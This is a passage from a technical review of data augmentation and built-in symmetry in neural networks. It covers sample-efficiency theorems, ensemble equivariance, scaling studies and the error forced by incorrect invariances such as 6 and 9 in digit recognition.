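where |S| is the number of transformations in the set. (Two further factors, the size of the target function and the noise in the labels, are folded into the constant here.) The second term stops mattering once |S| is larger than about r/r_inv. The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Suppose the estimator fits a linear function of the 20 numbers in the list. The function has 21 coefficients, one weight per position and a constant. An invariant linear function has the same weight in every position, so it needs only 2. Ignoring constant factors, the error is 21/n without augmentation and 2/n with all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The error is 4.1/n with ten random orders and 2.2/n with a hundred.

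The reason is that the true function is invariant, so any part of the estimate that isn't invariant is noise. For this estimator, augmenting the data with S is the same as averaging the estimate over S. Averaging leaves the invariant part unchanged, but it reduces the expected squared size of the rest by a factor of |S|, because each random transformation changes that part differently.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also prove that a single random set S works for every invariant target function in the space at once, even if an adversary picks the function after seeing S. For this, S only needs to be larger by a logarithmic factor.

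Exact invariance requires averaging over many more transformations than approximate invariance does. Suppose a network's outputs on the four quarter turns of an image are a, b, c and d, and we average over turns of 0, 90 and 180 degrees but not 270. The average for the original image is (a + b + c)/3, and for the image turned by 90 degrees it is (b + c + d)/3. These are equal only if a = d. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove in general that if the function space is rich enough to contain every kind of asymmetry, exact invariance requires averaging over the whole group.

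A less expressive model may need fewer transformations. For linear functions of 20 numbers, the 20 cyclic shifts of the list are enough, because they move each weight through every position once. A smaller set can also be exact if the transformations are weighted unequally.

The theorem covers classical estimators that are linear in the data, not neural networks trained by gradient descent. It also assumes that every version of an input is equally likely in the data.

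Chemists face the same question for rotations in three dimensions when they build interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Rotating the atoms leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with them. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that augmentation can give exact symmetry if the model is a polynomial and the rotations form a suitable grid. The number of rotations in the grid grows at least with the cube of the polynomial's degree, so doubling the degree requires at least eight times as many rotations. With random rotations, the error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error requires four times as many copies.

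*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how many rotated copies a flexible network needs. If the farthest relevant atom is 4 ångströms away and the model has to resolve positions to 0.1 ångströms, covering the sphere takes 4π·4²/0.1² ≈ 20,000 copies. The paper describes this as attainable, especially for large datasets that already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. The estimate is much larger than the theorem's numbers because it covers every orientation, whereas the theorem only concerns when extra copies stop reducing the average error.

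### Invariance away from the training data

The augmented loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training images and their transformed copies, so it doesn't directly constrain the outputs for other inputs.

Lyle and colleagues found that the invariance a network learns from augmentation can fail to carry over to other kinds of images. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits augmented with quarter turns and measured how much the output varied across the four orientations of each test image. As training went on, this variance fell on new digits but rose on pictures of clothing.

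Large image classifiers have a similar problem. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how fast a network's output departs from perfect equivariance as a transformation begins, much like the slope s in the small-rotation calculation. The classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for images from other sources.

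The same study compared 410 classifiers and found that larger models, larger datasets and modern training methods increased equivariance much more than Blur-Pool, an architectural change meant to make networks less sensitive to shifts. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found that augmentation makes a network's intermediate features more equivariant, and that making the network smaller does too. The two results on size seem to conflict, possibly because intermediate features can be less equivariant than the network's final output.

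### Averaging many networks

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel proved that if the networks are infinitely wide and train on every transformation in a finite group, their average output over all possible starting weights is exactly equivariant (or invariant, if the labels are). This holds at every stage of training and for any input, including inputs nothing like the training data, although the individual networks are usually not equivariant.

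*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result to networks of ordinary width and to the random augmentation that people actually use. The proof is fairly intuitive for quarter turns:

1. Take any network and turn all its filters by 90 degrees. The new network gives an image the same output that the old network gives the image turned the other way.
2. Random starting weights have no preferred direction, so the original network and its turned version are equally likely at the start.
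3. The augmented loss is the same for both, so training changes them in matching ways and they stay equally likely.
4. The average over all starting weights therefore includes all four turned versions of every network in equal proportion, which makes it invariant.

The argument requires an architecture that allows turned versions of its filters, which it may not do if the filters have a lopsided shape. The paper tested this with ensembles of 1,000 small networks trained on MNIST with random quarter turns. It measured orbit same prediction, the average number of an image's four orientations that get the same prediction as the original. On greyscale photographs, which were not in the training data, this was 3.89 out of 4 with symmetric filter shapes and 3.66 with lopsided ones. Even the better ensemble wasn't perfectly invariant, because 1,000 networks only approximate the average over all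 starting weights.

Gerken and Kessel trained smaller ensembles of convolutional networks on FashionMNIST clothing images, augmented with every rotation in a group of 4, 8 or 16. They then measured orbit same prediction on MNIST digits. This is the number of rotations in the group that leave the prediction unchanged, so the maximum score is the size of the group.

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
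|---|---|---|---|
| One augmented network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Ensemble of 100 augmented networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Built-in equivariance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalization | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

For quarter turns, a single augmented network kept its prediction on 80% of the turned images (an average of 2.41 out of 3), and the ensemble on 95%. The network with built-in equivariance kept its prediction on all of them. It was not perfect for finer rotations, because turning a grid of pixels by 45 degrees means estimating new pixel values, so the ensemble could match it there.

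The difference was bigger when networks predicted the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn doesn't change its energy. On random inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. The averages of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

An ensemble of 100 networks takes 100 times as much computation to train and run as one network. For a small group, averaging one network's outputs over the orbit takes less computation and gives exact invariance. But many people already train ensembles to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and they get the extra invariance without additional computation. The ensemble also doesn't have to be the same size as the group.

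According to *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024), at infinite width the average of an ensemble of ordinary networks trained with augmentation converges to the average of an ensemble of networks with the symmetry built in.

### Augmentation against built-in symmetry at scale

Real systems are single finite-width networks or small ensembles of them, so the choice between augmentation and built-in symmetry still matters. A common view is that built-in symmetry helps when data is scarce, but that a plain network can learn the symmetry given enough data and computing power.

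AlphaFold 3 dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2. It generates molecular structures with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. According to *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, the program randomly rotates and shifts the noisy input during both training and generation. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* attributes the architectural changes partly to experience with AlphaFold 2 and partly to the need to handle many types of molecule without too many special cases.

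AlphaFold 3 also aligns the predicted and true structures before computing the loss, so the loss doesn't depend on the orientation of the prediction. The Boltz-1 paper argues that this is theoretically unsound, because a network could memorise a structure and return it in the same orientation whatever the orientation of the noisy input. Its training loss would be close to zero, but it could fail badly at generation, because each generation step blends the prediction with the current noisy structure and the two need to have the same orientation.

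AlphaFold 3's success doesn't show that augmentation was the better choice, because many other things changed at the same time. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a standard transformer and an equivariant transformer, whose designs were otherwise as similar as possible, to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide.

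When data was limited, the plain transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when the network was trained for thousands of passes through the data. When data was practically unlimited, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the plain one at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Augmentation made no difference in this case, since the network used each example only once. So augmentation can make up for a shortage of data, but a plain network still needs more computation to reach the same error.

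That advantage is measured in theoretical operations, and equivariant networks often run less efficiently on real hardware. In these experiments, two models with the same theoretical operation count could differ by a factor of ten in training time. Brehmer and colleagues also note that they tested only one task and used far fewer operations than the roughly 10²⁵ used to train the largest language models at the time.

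Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained interatomic potentials on up to 34 million molecules and fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the computing budget. A larger γ means that the error falls faster as the budget grows.

| Network | Symmetry | γ | Error reduction from 10 times the computation |
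|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | none built in | 0.14 | 1.4-fold |
| EGNN | built in, using vectors | 0.17 | 1.5-fold |
| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles | 0.26 | 1.8-fold |
| eSEN | built in, using higher-order features | 0.40 | 2.5-fold |

With 1,000 times the computation, the error would fall about 16-fold for eSEN and less than 3-fold for the plain network. The pattern was similar when computation was measured in training time instead of operations.

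Augmentation did not change the plain network's exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes, the plain network overfitted without augmentation. With augmentation, its exponent returned to 0.14, as with fresh data, and eSEN's lead kept growing. Adding a loss term for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule helped slightly when data was the limiting factor, but each step needed about six times as much compute and the exponent stayed the same. Averaging predictions over rotated copies at test time reduced the error by a constant factor, and the benefit soon levelled off.

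Symmetry alone may not explain the differences in exponents. The four networks differ in other ways, such as how many atoms each message takes into account. Every version of eSEN has rotational symmetry built in, yet its exponent also improved with higher-order features, so some of the gain must come from richer features. The experiments also left out denoising pretraining, which some of the best plain potentials use.

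Both studies found an advantage for built-in symmetry at every scale they tested, but they disagree about whether that advantage grows with scale, perhaps because they used different tasks and architectures. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not include a standard transformer, because its training became unstable on their task.

Many developers of interatomic potentials use plain networks, which have no built-in equivariance. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) proposes a compromise, an added training objective that encourages a plain network's internal features to be equivariant. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored how well current models respect rotation, from 0 to 1. Models with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98, while the plain PET, ORB and AllScaip models scored close to 0. The paper recommends training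 the plain models on more rotated copies, then repeating the test to see whether the symmetry has improved.

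## When is the taught invariance wrong, and how much error must follow?

Augmentation pushes a network toward invariance whether or not the task has the symmetry. If the training program turns a printed 6 upside down and keeps the label, the network trains on a picture of a 9 labeled "6". The resulting error depends on how often such conflicts occur in the data. A perfectly invariant classifier has a minimum error that training cannot remove.

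### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic invariance

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, sort every pair of an input and a transformation into three types. Let p(x) be the probability of the input x in the data and f(x) its true label. Suppose that x occurs in the data and that a model is invariant to the transformation g. Then the model's invariance at x under g is

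- correct if g·x also occurs in the data and f(g·x) = f(x),
- incorrect if g·x also occurs in the data but f(g·x) ≠ f(x),
- extrinsic if g·x does not occur in the data, so that p(g·x) = 0.

A half turn maps a 0 to another 0, so invariance to the half turn is correct for that digit. A 6 becomes a 9, so the invariance is incorrect. A 4 becomes an upside-down 4, which nobody writes, so the invariance is extrinsic. The type also depends on the transformation. Turning the 6 by only five degrees gives a slightly slanted 6, so invariance to that rotation is correct.

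An earlier paper by some of the same researchers classified an invariance once for the whole task, and a single conflicting input made it incorrect. By that standard, half turns are incorrect for digit recognition, although they don't change the label of a 0 or an 8. Classifying each pair separately makes it possible to measure how much of the data has a conflict.

Only incorrect pairs guarantee errors. Extrinsic pairs create no conflict between two real inputs, although they can make learning harder in other ways.

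### Total dissent

An invariant classifier gives every member of an orbit the same label. If the members have different true labels, the classifier must get some of them wrong. Its best choice is the majority label, which is the label with the most probability in the orbit. (With three or more labels, this can be less than half.) The probability of the members with any other label is the total dissent of the orbit:

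k(Gx) = min over y of Σ p(z) · 1[f(z) ≠ y],

where the sum runs over the members z of the orbit, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For continuous transformations such as rotation by any angle, an integral replaces the sum.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error rate of an invariant classifier is at least the total dissent k(Gx) summed over all orbits. The error rate is the probability of the misclassified inputs, summed over orbits. The classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so its error there is at least k(Gx). A sufficiently flexible invariant network can reach this bound by giving every orbit its majority label.

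The paper works through a case with four inputs, x₀ to x₃, and a transformation that swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The first pair have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The second pair share a label and have a combined probability of 0.3. An invariant classifier must give x₀ and x₁ the same label. If it chooses the label of x₁, it misclassifies x₀ and has an error of 0.3. If it chooses the label of x₀, the error is 0.4. It can classify the second pair correctly, so its lowest possible error is 0.3. An unconstrained classifier could get all four inputs right.

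The earlier paper's bound assumed that all versions of an input are equally common. Without that assumption, the error a conflict causes depends on how unevenly probability is spread across the orbit. If x₀ had a probability of 0.01 and x₁ had 0.69, the same conflict would cause only one percentage point of error.

Enlarging the group never lowers the bound, because it merges orbits and all inputs in an orbit must get the same label, but it can leave the bound unchanged. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 20 points on a circle, 14 blue and 6 orange. A reflection pairs up the points, and six of the ten pairs have one point of each colour, so a reflection-invariant classifier gets at least 6 points wrong, or 30%. If the classifier is invariant to all rotations, the circle is a single orbit. The best it can do is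 label every point blue, which also gets 6 points wrong.

Wang and colleagues checked the theorem on a coloured square, using a network invariant to horizontal shifts. A fraction c of the square's rows each had a single colour. In the other rows, the most common colour filled a fraction m of the width. The bound is therefore (1 − c)(1 − m), or 24% when c = 0.4 and m = 0.6. Across 30 combinations of c and m, the network's error was always within three percentage points of the bound.

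### When the answer is a number or an arrow

If the task is to predict a number, an invariant network must output the same number for the whole orbit. With squared error, the best choice is the average of the true answers, weighted by how common each version is. The remaining error is the variance of the true answers, so

error ≥ Σ p(Gx) · Var_Gx[f],

where the sum runs over orbits and p(Gx) is the probability of the whole orbit. Suppose an orbit has two members. One has a true answer of 4 and accounts for three quarters of the orbit's probability, and the other has a true answer of 0. The best single output is 3, and the variance is ¾·1 + ¼·9 = 3. If this orbit makes up a fifth of the data, it adds 0.6 to the mean squared error.

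An equivariant network's output has to turn with the input, so the calculation needs one more step. Before taking the variance, one turns each true answer back to the orientation of the original input. (This simple form holds for rotations and reflections, which don't change the length of the output.)

For example, suppose a network takes a photograph of an object and outputs an arrow of length 1 in the direction the object would fall. The camera is always upright, and the object may be in any of four orientations. The right answer is always "down", so the true answers have no variance and an invariant network can have zero error. An equivariant network must turn its arrow with the object. Turning each of the four true arrows back by the object's rotation gives one arrow in each direction, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, so the network's best output is no arrow.

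Wang and colleagues tested both bounds with randomly generated functions on orbits of four inputs, repeating the experiment 100 times for each. The invariant network's error was 1.002 times the theoretical minimum on average, and the equivariant network's was 1.001 times.

### Printed and handwritten digits

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks of similar size on 5,000 images of digits. One was ordinary, and the other was exactly invariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square. They did this with both printed digits and MNIST handwriting.

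If a printed 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, the two digits share an orbit. Together they make up about 20% of the data, and an invariant network must get at least half of them wrong, so its error rate is at least 10%. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The row for the other eight printed digits averages the paper's figures for each digit.

| Digits | Ordinary network | Invariant network | Predicted maximum for invariant network |
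|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, all | 96.62 | 92.50 | 90 |
| Printed 6 | 94.93 | 63.08 | 50 |
| Printed 9 | 96.13 | 76.17 | 50 |
| Printed, other eight | 96.7 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Handwritten, all | 98.21 | 96.15 | – |
| Handwritten 6 | 97.99 | 93.71 | – |
| Handwritten 9 | 96.81 | 95.34 | – |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.62 | 91.84 | – |
| Handwritten 5 | 98.47 | 95.04 | – |
| Handwritten 4 | 98.08 | 95.49 | – |
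| Handwritten 7 | 97.04 | 95.67 | – |

On printed digits, the invariant network's loss of accuracy came almost entirely from 6 and 9. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on the other eight digits on average, and more than two points better on 8.

The invariant network also scored 92.5%, above its predicted maximum of 90%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the 90% figure assumes that every 9 becomes a 6 when turned, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the two shapes differ slightly in some fonts. The predicted 50% for each digit is also only an average of the two, so an invariant network could get every 6 right and every 9 wrong.

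On handwritten digits, the invariant network did much better on 6 and 9, probably because people write them in more distinct ways. But the reflections caused new confusions, because a 2 flipped vertically resembles a handwritten 5, and a 4 resembles a 7 after a quarter turn and a flip. The 2 lost almost seven percentage points, more than the 6 did. Checking only for the well-known conflict between 6 and 9 would therefore miss the most damaging one in this dataset.

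### A robot with two tasks

Wang and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm by imitation. Its policy network took an image of the workspace and output a movement. In one version, the network was equivariant to left-right mirroring, so mirroring the image mirrored the movement.

The robot had two tasks. In stacking, it had to put a green triangle on a blue cube. Mirroring is correct for this task because a mirrored scene needs a mirrored movement. In sorting, it had to push a red cube to one side and a yellow triangle to the other. Mirroring is wrong for this task because each object must go to the same side even when the scene is mirrored.

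For any sorting scene and its mirror image, the equivariant policy must push the cube in opposite directions, so it can succeed in at most one of them. If each scene is as common as its mirror image, the policy succeeds in at most half of the sorting attempts. If a share c of the tasks are stacking, its overall success rate is at most c + ½(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.5c, which is 80% when 60% of the tasks are stacking.

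Each policy was trained on 400 demonstrations, and the share of stacking tasks varied between experiments. The equivariant policy's success rate closely followed the predicted maximum, while an ordinary network's stayed fairly stable. Both policies could distinguish the tasks by the colours of the blocks, but this did not help the equivariant policy sort, because mirroring the scene doesn't change the colours.

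### From exact invariance to augmentation

The theorem covers exactly invariant classifiers. An augmented network is only approximately invariant, so it can sometimes avoid the error. The calculation below is not from Wang and colleagues, but it follows from counting the labels the network sees in training.

Take a font in which a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6. Let p₆ and p₉ be the shares of the two digits in the data, and suppose the training program turns each image by 180 degrees with probability q and keeps its label. A training image that looks like a 6 is then either an upright 6, with probability p₆(1 − q), or a turned 9, with probability p₉q. So the share of these images that have the label 6 is

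P(label 6 | looks like 6) = p₆(1 − q) / (p₆(1 − q) + p₉q).

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies, so a flexible network with enough data will output those frequencies. The table shows the probability it gives to the correct label on ordinary upright images.

| Chance of a half turn, q | 6 and 9 equally common | 9s four times as common: on a 6 | 9s four times as common: on a 9 |
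|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When the digits are equally common, the formula reduces to 1 − q. The network becomes less confident as q rises, but it still classifies every upright image correctly while q is below ½. At q = ½, the two labels are equally likely. Above ½, most images that look like a 6 have the label 9, so the network gets every upright digit wrong, which is worse than the 50% error of the best invariant classifier.

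When 9s are four times as common as 6s, the network calls every image a 9 for any q between 0.2 and 0.8. It misclassifies every 6, so its error rate is 20%, which equals the total dissent of the orbit. An augmentation that turns only a little more than a fifth of the images can therefore reduce accuracy as much as exact invariance does.

Full-group augmentation always reaches the bound under these ideal conditions. It spreads each example evenly over its orbit, so every member of the orbit receives labels in the same proportions. The best prediction is then the majority label, or the average label if the task is to predict a number. For example, random quarter turns produce upright and upside-down copies equally often, which gives the same confusion as q = ½ in the table.

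Rotations of at most 15 degrees avoid the problem because they never turn a 6 into a 9, but this works only because the invariance is approximate. Twelve rotations of 15 degrees make a half turn, so a network exactly invariant to every small rotation of every possible image would have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label. An augmented network's output can change a little with each rotation. The training copies of a 6 are never rotated more than 15 degrees from the original, so this augmentation doesn't prevent the output from changing to "9" at larger angles.

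Accuracy alone can hide the damage. With equally common digits and q = 0.3, accuracy on upright images is 100% but confidence is only 70%. Berman and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. Here it is 0.3.

Berman and colleagues tested the effect of incorrect invariance on points arranged in spirals at different heights, using a network that ignored height. When most of the data had conflicting labels at different heights, the network's accuracy was below about 70% and its calibration error reached 25%. The calibration of a network that could use height changed little. They designed the dataset to show that the harm is possible, and they don't expect it in every case.

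### A theorem about bias

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun prove a result that applies directly to augmentation and doesn't require the transformations to form a group. Let f* be the true function, f the trained network and T(x) a randomly transformed copy of x. A level set of f* is a set of inputs with the same true output.

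The theorem has two conditions. Some copies must leave their level set, so that

Σ E ‖y − f*(T(x))‖² > 0,

and the network must be flexible enough to fit all the copies with their original labels, so that

Σ E ‖y − f(T(x))‖² = 0.

Both sums run over the training examples. It follows that f differs from f*, which Balestriero and colleagues call irreducible bias. On a copy that has left its level set, the network outputs the old label y, but the true answer is different. More training cannot remove this difference, because the network already fits its training data perfectly.

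A random crop of a dog photo might show only grass. If the label stays "dog", a network that fits the crop perfectly will classify that patch of grass as a dog. Balestriero and colleagues use this argument to help explain why heavy cropping lowers accuracy on some ImageNet classes.

The theorem proves that a difference exists, but it does not estimate the size of that difference or imply that test accuracy falls. If no test image resembles the patch of grass, the mistake has no effect on test accuracy.

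The zero-error condition also rules out identical images with different labels. In the font where an upside-down 9 is identical to a 6, random half turns would label the same image both 6 and 9, and no network can fit both labels. The bias theorem therefore applies only when the mislabelled copies differ at least slightly from the correctly labelled images. When they are identical, total dissent measures the unavoidable error.

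Changing the label along with the input avoids the bias. A program that turns a printed 6 upside down could relabel it 9, just as AlphaGo Zero rotated the recommended moves with the board. For photographs, Balestriero and colleagues give the example of MixUp, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Relabelling works only if the programmer knows how the transformation changes the label, which is easy for digits but hard for a crop that may have removed the dog.

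### Is an upside-down 6 really a 9?

Researchers disagree about how to classify the standard example. Wang and colleagues treat the 6 as a case of incorrect invariance because a half turn makes it a 9. *RECON* (2025) similarly argues that fully rotation-equivariant methods give the two classes equivalent representations, which later steps struggle to separate.

In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) treat 6 and 9 as different digits that merely look alike. On this view, an upside-down 6 is still a 6, so rotation doesn't change the true label. The only asymmetry is that upside-down 6s are rare in the data, which they call distributional symmetry breaking. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the invariance would be extrinsic, not incorrect. As support, Lawrence and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues' invariant network classified the digits with high accuracy.

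That is true for handwriting, where the invariant network scored 93.71% on 6 and 95.34% on 9. It is much less true for printed digits, where the network scored 63.08% and 76.17%.

The disagreement matters in practice. If a turned 9 is identical to a 6, a rotation-invariant network can never separate them, however much data it has. If the two are only similar, total dissent is zero and the network can in principle learn the difference. It still loses accuracy because it must rely on small details of shape instead of orientation, but a larger training set should help.

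Whether an invariance is wrong, and how much error it forces, depends on the dataset. In *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, Romero and Lohit (2021) built a test in which rotating an image can change its label. They took only the 6s from MNIST, rotated them by random angles, and labelled each image "6" if the rotation was within 90 degrees of upright and "9" otherwise. Half of every orbit is therefore labelled "6" and half "9", so the total dissent is 0.5. A fully rotation-equivariant network scored 50.0%, as the theorem predicts, while a network that could learn equivariance to only some rotations scored 100%.

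House numbers in street photographs are closer to this extreme than handwriting is. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) reports that 6s and 9s on houses are usually indistinguishable when rotated, unlike handwritten ones, so some of its experiments leave out both classes. Even without them, an ordinary network's error rose from 2.09% to 5.39% when the digits were rotated, so rotation also causes errors that don't come from confusing 6s with 9s.

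Lawrence and colleagues found that training with random quarter turns slightly lowered accuracy on upright MNIST digits. An ordinary network classified 98.8% of upright test digits correctly without augmentation and 97.6% with it, so the error rate doubled from 1.2% to 2.4%. When the test digits were turned at random, the unaugmented network classified only 40.7% correctly. Augmentation with quarter turns is therefore a mistake for digits that always arrive upright, but a network that must classify digits in any orientation needs it, even though some 6s and 9s will then be impossible to tell apart.

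## Can augmentation hurt when the labels really are invariant?

Augmentation can lower accuracy even when every transformation preserves the label. In that case no two versions of an input have conflicting labels, so total dissent is zero and a perfect invariant classifier exists. But real data often contain regularities that the true rule doesn't need. A direction the rule ignores may be correlated with one it uses, and augmentation prevents the network from exploiting that correlation.

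### A second copy of the signal

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and x₂ happens to equal x₁ in all the data. Flipping the sign of x₂ never changes the label. A programmer fits the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to plenty of data in which x₁² averages 1, with a weight decay penalty of strength 1. The quantity to minimise is

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂²,

which is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = ⅓. The model outputs two thirds of the right answer, so its mean squared error is 1/9, or about 0.11.

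If the program flips the sign of x₂ half the time, the first term splits, as in the earlier linear example, and the quantity becomes

(w₁ − 1)² + w₂² + w₁² + w₂².

The minimum is now at w₁ = ½ and w₂ = 0. The model outputs half the right answer, and its error on the original data is 0.25, more than twice what it was before. The penalty discourages large weights, and a model with two copies of the signal can produce the same output with smaller weights.

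The unaugmented model's error rises if the correlation breaks. On inputs where x₂ = −x₁, its two terms cancel and its error is 1, while the augmented model's error is still 0.25. The better choice depends on whether future inputs will look like the training data.

### Easy tasks that become hard

Losing a correlated direction can also change the kind of problem a model has to solve. Wang and colleagues give an example with four points in three dimensions, two in each class. In coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₃), the points labelled +1 can be at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and those labelled −1 at (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1).

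A linear classifier can label all four points correctly from the sign of x₃. The label also equals x₁ times x₂, so a rule that ignores x₃ fits the data perfectly and is invariant to flipping the sign of x₃. None of the flipped points occurs in the data, so this invariance is extrinsic.

A linear classifier that is invariant to the flip must set the weight on x₃ to zero, so its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To get the first two points right, it needs w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0. Likewise, the other two points require 2b < 0. The classifier cannot satisfy both conditions, so it gets at most three of the four points right. This is the exclusive-or problem, in which the answer depends on whether two binary inputs differ.

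Augmentation does the same thing to a linear model. After random flips, x₃ is uncorrelated with the label, as x₁ and x₂ already were. Least squares then sets every weight to zero, although it would have fitted the original points exactly. A more flexible network could still learn the product x₁x₂, so augmentation does harm here by making the rule harder to learn.

Wang and colleagues tested a larger version, the Swiss roll, which has two interleaved spirals of points at different heights, one spiral for each class. An ordinary network can separate the classes with a horizontal plane, but an invariant network, which ignores height, has to trace the boundary between the spirals. They mixed this dataset in varying proportions with one in which the same points occur at both heights with the same labels, and trained on 200 points at a time. As the share of the first, extrinsic dataset rose, the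 invariant network got worse and the ordinary network got better.

That experiment used a network with the invariance built in. In a similar experiment, Lawrence and colleagues instead trained a small ordinary network with random changes of height as augmentation. Augmentation lowered its accuracy, and the drop in accuracy grew as a larger fraction of one spiral's points moved to a separate height.

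In a third test, Wang and colleagues returned to the simulated robot that pushes a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. In the earlier experiment, a scene and its mirror image both occurred, so a mirror-equivariant policy had to fail in one of them. This time they divided the shades of grey into ten bins and coloured the left side of the workspace with a random shade from the odd-numbered bins and the right side with one from the even-numbered bins. A mirrored scene has the shades on the wrong sides, so it never occurs in the data.

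The equivariant policy could now in principle succeed every time by learning which shades mark the left. It succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, above the 50% expected without using the shades, so it had learned some of the pattern. An ordinary network, which could tell left from right by position alone, succeeded in 99.5%.

These examples were designed to be harmful, but extrinsic invariance can also improve performance, as an earlier paper by some of the same researchers found. Predicting whether it will help or hurt requires knowing how much more often some versions of an input occur than others in real data, and whether that imbalance carries information about the label.

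### Can a classifier spot the transformed data?

Lawrence and colleagues propose a simple test for distributional symmetry breaking, the situation in which an input and its transformed version are not equally likely in the data. The test needs no labels:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to each input in the second half, and leave the first half alone.
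3. Train a small network to tell which half an input belongs to.
4. Measure its accuracy on new inputs prepared in the same way.

If all versions of an input are equally common, transforming the data doesn't change their distribution, and no classifier can tell transformed inputs from the originals with better than 50% accuracy. If the data always come in one orientation, a classifier can detect most of the transformed inputs.

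A classifier can't detect every transformed image when the group of transformations is finite. Suppose every image in a dataset is upright and the transformations are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Half of the test images are originals, and the other half are rotated by one of these angles at random. A quarter of that second half are rotated by 0 degrees, so an eighth of all test images are transformed but still upright. The best classifier calls every upright image an original and is wrong on that eighth, so its accuracy is at most 87.5%. For a group of |G| transformations that all give different results, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − 1/(2|G|).

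The same reasoning covers partial alignment. If an orbit has r versions and the data contain version i with probability θᵢ, the best possible accuracy is

1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ),

because the classifier picks the more likely source for each version and is wrong whenever the other source produced it. If an image occurs equally often in two of its four orientations, for example, the best accuracy is 75%.

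All the datasets in the table except MNIST and the crystals use three-dimensional rotations, for which the ceiling is practically 100% because a random rotation almost never leaves an object unchanged.

| Dataset | Contents | Classifier accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (quarter turns) | handwritten digits | 86.9 |
| ModelNet40 | 3D models of objects | 93.9 |
| QM9 | small organic molecules | 98.3 |
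| QM7b | small organic molecules | 89.7 |
| rMD17, aspirin | snapshots from a simulation | 97.9 |
| rMD17, ethanol | snapshots from a simulation | 79.8 |
| OC20 | molecules on catalyst surfaces | 99.3 |
| Crystals as text (reordering the atoms) | descriptions of materials | 95 |

MNIST comes close to its ceiling of 87.5%, so nearly all of its digits are recognisably upright. The results for molecules are more surprising. The QM9 files store molecules in a canonical orientation, even though rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. *Platonic Transformers* (2025), a paper on equivariant networks, expresses the usual view that these molecules have "no canonical orientation", which is true only of the physics. Lawrence and colleagues explain that the coordinates were generated by CORINA, a commercial program with options to align molecules by default. In OC20, the catalyst surface always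 lies flat along two of the axes.

The test is not sensitive to the size of the classifier. On QM9, a network with only 27,000 parameters reached 98.0%. But the test can still miss an alignment that is hard to recognise, as happens with the Swiss roll. When both spirals lie at the same height, any point at another height must have been transformed, and the classifier reaches the 75% ceiling for a group of two. When each spiral has its own height, the classifier has to identify a point's spiral to determine whether its height is wrong. It scores 50%, as if the data had no alignment, even though augmentation does the most damage in this case.

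### Does the orientation predict the label?

A strong alignment may be unrelated to the task. For example, if a program stores every molecule with its longest axis pointing the same way, a molecule's orientation may be of little help in predicting its energy. Lawrence and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which compares orientations with labels.

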